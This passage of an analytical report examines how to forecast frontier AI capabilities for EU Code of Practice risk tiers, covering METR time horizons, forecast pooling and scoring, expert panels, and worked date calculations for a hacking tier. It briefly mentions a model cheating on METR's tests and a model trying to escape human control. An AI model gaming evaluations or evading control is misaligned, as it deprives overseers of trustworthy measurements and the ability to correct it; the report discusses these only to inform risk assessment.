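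They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The trend therefore seems sound as an index of ability on this suite, but the hours on the vertical axis are less certain. The hours matter most to forecasters beyond the existing tasks, where nothing guarantees that a 100-hour task will be harder than a 20-hour one by the margin the current line implies.

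The human times are also uncertain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a recalculation from late November, allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable, since a systematic error the size of the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

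Time horizons also depend on which humans METR timed. On a set of METR's own software changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take someone who knows the project seven to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. For misuse by outsiders, the freelancer may be the better comparison, because an outside attacker doesn't know the target's systems either.

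Another common objection to 50% horizons is that nobody would hire a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend, and Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. But 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in their data, and about ten times shorter for Opus 4.6, at roughly 70 minutes against 12 hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

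The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed 97% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks, though about a third would be solved on the first attempt. A time horizon does not show whether a given dangerous task is in that third.

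The most important objection for risk analysis is that test tasks are cleaner than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) noted that reinforcement learning works best in such settings, so developers can make faster progress on these tasks than on others. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter, and that OpenAI's horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

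METR has made some of the same points. In January, one of the original paper's lead authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones, which is METR's best argument that the trend carries over even if the level does not. Naam's comparison covers only a few months, but it and the poor results on judgement in November are evidence against that argument.

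The gap probably matters less for cyber offence than for the other risks in the Code. An intruder either gets into a network or does not, so real attacks are nearly as easy to score as METR's tasks, and developers can train models on them in the same way. A model that tried to escape human control would also need to plan around people and events that no scorer can check. Extending a software horizon to that risk could give too early a date, but the error would have to be large to outweigh the 13 months by which the March 2025 trend was late.

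## Expert panels and pooled forecasts across providers

The trends METR fitted in March 2025 fell behind actual progress because a fitted curve only continues the pace in its data. Structured forecasting instead turns people's judgement into probabilities that analysts can combine and later check. In March 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed using it across the industry.

### Questions, pools and scores

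"Will AI be dangerous at hacking by 2028?" is a poor forecasting question because honest people could still disagree about the answer in 2028. A better one is "Will the UK AI Security Institute report before 1 January 2028 that a model completed the institute's 32-step network attack in at least nine of ten attempts?" The question also needs resolution rules for who decides the answer and what happens if the institute changes the test or stops publishing results.

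The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. A forecasting question about a time horizon of 100 hours would have had no clear answer unless its author had decided beforehand how to treat cheating.

Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability and questions about dates with a probability distribution.

Suppose five forecasters give the hacking question probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. There are three common ways to pool them.

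| Method | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer | 20% |
| Mean | 135% / 5 | 27% |
| Averaged odds | Geometric mean of the odds, converted back | 21% |

For the last row, the five probabilities become odds of 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 2.333. The fifth root of their product is 0.271, which converts back to a probability of 0.271/1.271, or 21%. Averaging the log-odds, the scale on which benchmark scores follow a straight line, gives the same result.

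If the most worried forecaster said 95% instead of 70%, the median would stay at 20%, the averaged odds would give 29% and the mean would give 32%. The median is a good choice if the extreme answer is a mistake, but not if that forecaster knows something the others don't. With averaged odds, a single answer of 0% makes the whole pool 0%. Organisers can avoid this by limiting answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

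The Brier score measures how good a probability was once the answer is known. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean, 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Averaged odds, 21% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
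| Average of the five individual scores | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In both columns, the mean forecast scores better than the individual forecasts do on average. This happens whenever forecasters disagree, and the gap equals the variance of their forecasts, here 0.054. But pooling cannot correct an error that everyone shares, so if all five forecasts are too low, the mean is too low as well.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports f can expect a score of

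p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who believes 60% but says 20% can expect 0.40 instead of 0.24. A single question says little about skill, though, since an event with a true probability of 20% still happens one time in five. Judging a forecaster takes dozens of resolved questions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the best-known standing panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It started in 2025 with 339 specialists: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI puts the same questions to a smaller group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

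*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence, collected in April and May 2026. The paper defines this as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

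It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the date by which the experts see an even chance is later than 2050. (The calculation is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

FRI's record on nearer questions gives some reason to doubt the late dates. In 2022 it ran a tournament for superforecasters and specialists that included questions about AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists in the field 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. On that question the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

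Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier case. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was 50%. Models have since beaten the newer FRI panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

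All these misses are on benchmarks, where progress has been fastest. A panel that underestimates future test scores can still be right that AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every office job. But the benchmark record is the relevant one for a risk tier defined by test results, and its errors would have delayed safeguards.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Experts have made fewer forecasts of the capabilities the Code covers. An early set appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that tested Gemini 1.0 models for abilities such as persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation. Eight professional forecasters estimated when models would do well on the tests, with median dates from 2025 to 2029 depending on the capability. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed, well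 before the Code existed, that a developer could commission outside forecasts tied to its own dangerous-capability tests.

FRI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) covers harm as well as capability. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.4% if safeguards such as screening of DNA orders and stronger protections on the models were also in place.

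Most of the specialists had expected models to reach that level only after 2030. Tests by SecureBio, the non-profit that built the troubleshooting test, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, before FRI published the study. The expected date was therefore at least five years too late. The forecast that the risk is five times higher if models can do this remains usable, because it does not depend on the date. A provider that uses expert judgement in its risk estimates under the Code may learn more by asking experts such conditional questions than by asking them for dates.

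### Models, platforms and scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its forecasts from an explicit model. The model starts from METR's time horizons and projects them forward using expected growth in compute and research effort. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research, so progress can accelerate as AI improves. One of its main milestones is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff.

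The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet measure well, such as the time horizon at which a model could do all that work, or whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The dates have moved in both directions. The group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had coding fully automated in 2027. Its revised model of December 2025 put the milestone several years later than its earlier model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after estimating that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

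The group also grades its own predictions, which is rare. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable indicators had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development expected after 12 months arrives after about 18. FRI's forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so the record of AI forecasting does not support moving every date earlier. A weakness of self-grading is that the forecasters choose how to measure success, but the group published its predictions in enough detail for others to repeat the grading.

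Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them using a median that gives more weight to recent ones. In late July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when developers would announce the first general AI system, and the median was October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered a less demanding question about "weakly general" AI, and the median was August 2028.

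In 2020, forecasters expected the general system in about 50 years. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (Todd, 2025), a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median forecast had moved to 2031 by December 2024. The July 2026 median is later than 2031, although METR's horizons grew faster than their long-run trend over the same period. Part of the reason is probably that the question also requires a system to assemble a complicated model car from its parts, so the forecast depends on robotics as well as language models.

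The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030 instead of giving a median forecast. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy run short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Governments from around 30 countries nominated advisers for the report, and such a broad group would have struggled to agree on a single date. The range is too wide to estimate when models will reach a given risk tier, but a company that plans only for the middle case would have to explain why it ignored the other two.

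### Why the dates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

| Forecast in 2026 | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling the model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
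| FRI experts | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |

FRI's definition of general AI requires success in every occupation, so it is met only when AI succeeds in the last one. The AI Futures Project's automated coder needs to succeed in only one field, where answers are easy to check. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder this decade and FRI's general AI in the 2040s without contradiction.

Some of the gap between forecasts is real disagreement, mainly about whether AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures model includes that feedback, and a forecaster who thinks experiments and chip supply will limit it will forecast a later date from the same data. METR's autumn 2026 review of progress inside Anthropic gives some support to the view that progress will be faster.

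The forecasts also differ partly because of method. Many panellists answer a long list of questions in one sitting and may start from how slowly past technologies spread, which tends to make forecasters react late to a real acceleration. The AI Futures Project starts from a recent exponential trend and has to justify any slowdown, so it risks extending a trend that is about to end.

None of these dates answers the question in Measure 1.1(2)(c), because none is about a particular company or the tiers in its Framework. A provider would have to ask its own questions. The Commission has considered having providers answer a shared set of questions.

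### The Taskforce's plan of March 2026

The signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed a common forecasting exercise. Twice a year, providers would answer the same questions about the Code's four specified risks. The exercise would pool their anonymised answers into an industry-wide estimate that each provider could use in its own Framework.

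CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* adds that the forecasts would inform risk assessments and that research organisations presented approaches to forecasting and risk evaluation. Participants also discussed realistic scenarios for testing whether models could manipulate people, for example through chatbots or widely distributed AI-written content. Harmful manipulation is probably the hardest of the four risks to forecast, because there is no long series of test scores to extrapolate. Agreed scenarios would provide a definite way to resolve a pooled forecasting question.

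Signatories asked how often they would have to answer and how taking part would affect their compliance with the Code. The AI Office said it would come back with a concrete approach.

Surveying forecasters twice a year seems about right. With a doubling time of four months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so an annual survey would be badly out of date before the next one. A quarterly survey would keep up better, but it would take more work and give forecasters little time to see how their last answers turned out.

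The Code allows companies to use a pooled forecast but does not require it, so the AI Office could not easily find a company in breach for not taking part. However, if most signatories took part, the pooled forecast would become a practical benchmark for what a provider "reasonably foresees", which may be one reason signatories raised the question of compliance.

### What has followed

Public accounts of the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, do not mention the plan. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes talks on copyright, "marginal-risk" clauses and monitoring models in use, and a closing overview of current initiatives. On 3 August, the AI Office published its report of the meeting, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

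Some companies' frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. According to the German article, the Office had not yet settled how to establish whether a competitor's model is less safe. Companies could use a pooled forecast that rivals will soon reach a dangerous tier to argue for relaxing safeguards as easily as for building them sooner. Any concrete approach should therefore state that a forecast about competitors does not by itself justify invoking such a clause.

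Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office presented recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, and that the AI Board heard a similar review two days later. His summaries of the two meetings do not mention a pooled forecast. A review of past developments could be the starting point for a forecast but could not replace one.

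### Why providers might not answer candidly

A company's honest forecast of its next model draws on its training plans, early test results and research ideas, all of which competitors would like to see. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from METR's published review, which shows how strongly a developer can want to keep such information private, even after giving an outside evaluator access. Anonymity helps only if there are enough respondents, and the European Commission describes the providers to which the Safety and Security chapter applies as a "small number".

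When few companies respond, a published mean can reveal individual answers. Suppose three companies answer a question and the published mean is 40%. A company that answered 30% knows that the other two answers add up to 90%. If a fourth company joins the next round, the others repeat their answers and the mean rises to 45%, anyone can work out that the newcomer answered 60%. Publishing only a median and a rough range, or withholding results until a minimum number of companies have replied, would reveal less. But with perhaps five to ten respondents, a well-informed competitor might still guess who gave the most extreme answer.

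Companies also have to consider how a regulator could use their answers. If a company forecasts an early date for a dangerous tier, the AI Office could ask why the matching security is not ready. If it forecasts a late date and a model reaches the tier sooner, the company may look careless or dishonest. The safest answer is a wide range close to the Metaculus forecast or the last pooled result, and a pool of such answers would contain almost no information that outsiders lacked.

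Formal requests for information carry a clearer penalty, since a misleading answer can lead to a fine. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. The first round of requests already included questions on safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not that simple. If the AI Office put forecasting questions in such a letter, lawyers would probably draft the replies so that they could not be proved wrong.

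A voluntary survey would work better if the AI Office could not see individual answers. An independent body could collect them and pass on only the pooled result. But the AI Office would then lose a useful check, because it could not compare a company's answer with the estimate in its Framework. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties already rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Verified figures on past compute and test scores would also make it harder for a company to submit a forecast that its own data contradict.

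Anonymity weakens the Brier score as well. The score rewards honest answers only if someone can link it to the forecaster, and improving it by a few hundredths of a point matters little to a company if an honest forecast could delay a product launch. The independent body could record which company made each forecast, score each company privately and give more weight to those with better records. A company can still influence the outcome of a question about its own models by postponing a training run or a test until after the deadline.

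Pooled forecasts must also comply with EU competition law, which prohibits coordination between competitors that restricts competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging information about some future product features can infringe this law. Exchanging aggregated data is less likely to do so if nobody can recover an individual company's information from it. The AI Office's encouragement would not by itself exempt the companies, so having few respondents creates a legal risk as well as threatening secrecy. An independent collector and a minimum number of respondents would help with both problems.

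Companies define their own risk tiers, so their answers to "When will you reach your next tier?" cannot be pooled. A common question has to describe the capability itself, such as completing a named simulated attack, and specify whether it means the respondent's own models or any company's. Suppose five companies each see a 20% chance of reaching a capability within a year. Averaging their forecasts gives 20%, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it is closer to 20%. The AI Office cares most about when the first company gets there, while a company planning its own safeguards needs its own date.

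Asking every company about the whole industry would ease several of these problems. A company's answer would reveal less about its own plans and wouldn't commit it to a date for its own model. Outsiders such as FRI's panel could answer the same question, and this larger, more mixed group would protect anonymity and could be scored in public. But the pool would contain less of the inside knowledge that makes providers worth asking, so the Taskforce would probably also need to ask companies about their own models and keep those answers out of the published results.

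## Turning a trend into a date for a risk tier

A provider can use a public trend to estimate when its own models will reach its next tier. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a measurable indicator that marks the tier.
2. Find where its best model stands on that indicator.
3. Choose a doubling time.
4. Calculate when the trend reaches the tier.
5. Adjust the date for the models it plans to train and for abilities that its tests may have missed.

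### An eight-hour tier for hacking

The cyber tier in METR's example framework shows how the first step can work. It covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at a cost similar to or below that of hiring human experts. METR makes this measurable with a time horizon, so that a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Evaluators must first draw out the model's full ability with good prompts and tools, a process called elicitation.

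Each part of this definition affects the date. In METR's data, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so requiring 80% reliability would delay the tier's date by about nine to 11 months at a doubling time of 131 days. The description includes a cost condition that the test does not measure, so a model that solved the challenges at ten times the cost of a human expert would pass the test without matching the description.

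The other tiers in the example are harder to convert into dates. The AI research tier also uses eight hours, on realistic machine-learning projects, but a model can instead reach it by more than doubling the speed of human researchers. For biological and chemical weapons, METR compares a model's test scores with those of three models whose developers had already taken precautions. It leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank. METR says the document does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

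For the cyber tier, METR cites Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), a study of AI agents in public hacking competitions. In March 2025, the agents' 50% horizon was about one hour of a median participant's time, so the eight-hour tier was three doublings away. Models would have reached it in April 2026 if the horizon doubled every 131 days, or in May 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated. The leading developers' models have probably passed this tier by now, in which case the developers need a higher tier to forecast.

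### Nine possible dates

Suppose a company finishes training its best model on 1 January 2027. On the company's own hacking tasks, the model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, but the evidence is consistent with anything from four to 24 hours. The company treats METR's tier as reached and sets its next tier at 64 hours, or eight working days for an expert.

The range of four to 24 hours is realistic because it spans a factor of six, close to the factor of 6.5 spanned by METR's confidence interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The range also has to allow for the choice of human experts. Petrov and Volkov found that their horizon estimate shifted with the share of top teams they counted as experts, although it stayed within the same order of magnitude.

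The company uses METR's three estimates of the doubling time, which are 89, 131 and 196 days. The institute's estimate for hacking alone is about 143 days, close to METR's middle estimate.

Going from 8 to 64 hours takes three doublings, so the central estimate is 3 × 131 = 393 days. The table gives all nine combinations.

| Horizon on 1 January 2027 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
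|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 126 days (May 2027) | 185 days (July 2027) | 277 days (October 2027) |
| 8 hours | 267 days (September 2027) | 393 days (January 2028) | 588 days (August 2028) |
| 4 hours | 356 days (December 2027) | 524 days (June 2028) | 784 days (February 2029) |

The earliest and latest dates are more than 21 months apart. If the company varies the starting horizon and keeps the middle doubling time, the dates span 339 days. If it varies the doubling time and starts from eight hours, they span 321 days. The starting horizon matters slightly more here because the tier is only three doublings away. For a tier at 512 hours, six doublings away, varying the doubling time would spread the dates over 642 days, while varying the starting horizon would still spread them over 339.

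A company's next tier is usually close, so it can improve its estimate a lot by testing its current model better. Narrowing the starting range to between 6 and 12 hours would cut that spread from 339 days to 131. The company can also control how well it tests, whereas nobody can measure next year's growth rate in advance.

### From a date to a model

The trend rises continuously, but a company gets new models only at intervals. Suppose this one expects to finish training a new model every April and October. At the middle rate, its October 2027 model would have a horizon of 34 hours and its April 2028 model 89 hours. The trend crosses 64 hours in January 2028, but the company would have no model above that threshold until April.

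To turn the nine dates into probabilities, the company has to decide how likely each input is. It might give eight hours a 50% chance and the other two starting values 25% each, and treat the doubling times the same way. Multiplying these gives the central combination a 25% chance and each corner of the table about 6%.

| Training ends | Chance that this is the first model above 64 hours | Chance of having one by then |
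|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 0% | 0% |
| October 2027 | 31% | 31% |
| April 2028 | 38% | 69% |
| October 2028 | 25% | 94% |
| April 2029 | 6% | 100% |

The April 2028 model is the most likely to be the first to reach the tier, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the company will need its safeguards six months earlier. The 0% for April 2027 comes from using only three values for each input. The fastest combination gives that model a horizon of 48 hours, so the real chance is small but not zero. One of the slower combinations reaches the tier on 5 October 2027, four days too late for the October model. Counting it would raise the October figure to 38%.

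The calculation also assumes that the two inputs are independent, which may be wrong. If the company has underestimated only its latest model, its horizon has also been growing faster than the company thinks. The fastest and slowest combinations would then be more likely than the table shows.

Because the Code's duty concerns having a model, the company should count from the end of training instead of the release date. METR's example goes further and requires stronger security before the company develops a model that reaches the tier. If the October run will use far more compute than usual, the company has reason to expect a model above the trend line.

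### Abilities that the tests missed

Petrov and Volkov give several examples of tests that underestimated models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the harness. On another hacking benchmark, InterCode-CTF, researchers raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92% in five weeks.

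Petrov and Volkov's own competition shows how much the team building the agent matters. The best outside agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while three agents from their organisation, Palisade Research, solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade's harness could not handle well. The outside team had spent about 500 hours developing its harness. If Palisade had tested models only with its own agents, it would have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

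A company can allow for this by raising its starting horizon. If it expects better tools to double the horizon, it should start from 16 hours, which moves the central date one doubling time earlier, from January 2028 to September 2027. But it should not count the same gain twice. If the upper limit of 24 hours already allows for better tools, the company needs no further adjustment. The company's past growth rate may also include some of this gain if it improved its harness between models.

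Better tools could push even the January model over the tier. If its true horizon is already 24 hours, they would need to lengthen it by a factor of only 2.7. The company would then have a model above its next tier before training a successor, and would probably learn this from its users.

### A tier beyond the range of current tests

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At the middle rate, the company's trend reaches 16 hours in May 2027 and 64 hours 262 days later, so for most of the forecast period the company could not reliably check whether capabilities were still following the trend.

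Evaluators could use longer tasks, but measuring how long people take to complete them would require a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempted 20 tasks of 64 hours, they would need 3,840 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person, and the tasks might be out of date by the time they finished. Simulated company networks take less work to reuse, since evaluators can count how many steps of an attack a model completes without timing people on every step, but the results do not convert directly into hours.

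The company could also set a rule in advance to treat the tier as reached once its tests can no longer show that a model is below it. On the central estimate, this could happen as early as May 2027, eight months before the trend reaches 64 hours. The rule may trigger safeguards too soon, but the company can apply it with existing tests.

### From an indicator to harm

Each of these dates is for reaching a time horizon of some number of hours. The weakest step in the procedure is judging whether a 64-hour horizon marks a real change in danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, and that there is little guidance on how to use them in a model of how harm occurs.

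Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to link benchmark results to the chance of success at one step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company through targeted emails and installs malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of successfully developing and deploying the malware at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the Cybench hacking benchmark, whose fastest solve times by human teams ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

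The experts put the attackers' chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If a company had defined a tier as doubling the attackers' chance of success from 25% to 50%, it could not tell from the second range whether such a model had reached that tier.

Much of the disagreement was between two discussion groups. For a buffer overflow task that took the fastest team 42 minutes, the final estimates were 35% to 45% in one group and 27% or 28% in the other. The group with higher estimates thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a capable model. The other group argued that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Murray and colleagues call this an "inference gap" and doubt that more puzzles of the same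 kind would close it. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model.

The study was a pilot. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the study. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The disagreement between the groups is still informative because it concerns whether the indicator means anything outside the test, which better measurements of the model would not settle.

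SaferAI, the non-profit behind the pilot, then led a larger project. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, they estimated the expected annual damage:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

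In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause €200,000 of damage per success. The total damage is €10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would be about €51 million. A time horizon is mainly evidence about the chance of success. The number of attackers also depends on the model's price, its safeguards and whether anyone can download it. Two companies whose models have the same horizon, and therefore the same tier date, could face very different risks.

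The researchers linked the factors to scores on two hacking benchmarks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says a direct formula from capability to risk would be preferable, but none exists, so the approach relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does. Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five experts, and a human expert checked the results.

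AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. The estimate fell for espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This may be partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the ranges they were given for attacks without AI.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times larger than that estimated by the simulated experts. The range of estimates also widened as the assumed capability increased, which is a problem for forecasting because forecasts concern the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can create a false sense of precision.

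These models are still useful for choosing an indicator. If most of the estimated increase comes from a larger number of attackers, a tier based only on difficult tasks will miss that increase. Rodriguez and others, whose work Ziosi and colleagues review, start with the steps that cost attackers most and estimate how much cheaper AI makes them. This approach might suit a tier that, like METR's, mentions the cost of human experts.

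Suppose that in the example serious danger could begin at a time horizon anywhere from 16 to 256 hours. At the middle rate, models would reach those horizons after 131 and 655 days. This 524-day range is wider than the one produced by uncertainty about either the starting horizon or the doubling time. The company can still put January 2028 in its Framework as the central date for its 64-hour tier, as long as it does not present this as the date when attacks will become much more harmful.

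### OpenAI from High to Critical

A company can move between two risk tiers within months. In its GPT-5.3-Codex System Card of 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, 208 days (about seven months) later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical.

In August, OpenAI described two ways for a model to reach Critical. It could find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither description is in hours, so a company has to choose an indicator before it can apply the doubling-time formula.

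At METR's three doubling times, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 in 208 days. If OpenAI's models followed one of these trends, its two levels were closer together than the eight- and 64-hour tiers in the example, which differ by a factor of eight. The 208-day interval is uncertain because GPT-5.3-Codex may not have fully met the High threshold in February. If a later model was the first to do so, the move between levels took fewer than 208 days.

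OpenAI's assessments went from High to Critical in a single step. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, its early-summer model, at High. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and less than four weeks later it confirmed that it was. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release after the first warning. The rollout began on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its protections as significantly stronger.

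According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), early evidence on Astra, an incident at Hugging Face, and rapid progress in internal research made work on safeguards during training more urgent. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI should have had an estimate for this step in its Framework. The AI Office could compare that estimate with what happened, which would be one of the first real backtests of a company's own forecast.

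### When AI speeds up AI research

All nine dates in the example assume a constant doubling time. The most important reason to expect it to shorten is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project builds this loop into its forecasts.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

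return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had each been growing about 3x a year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on AI, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect of AI on research must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

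They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real gain per point may be lower. They also think the gain per point is increasing.

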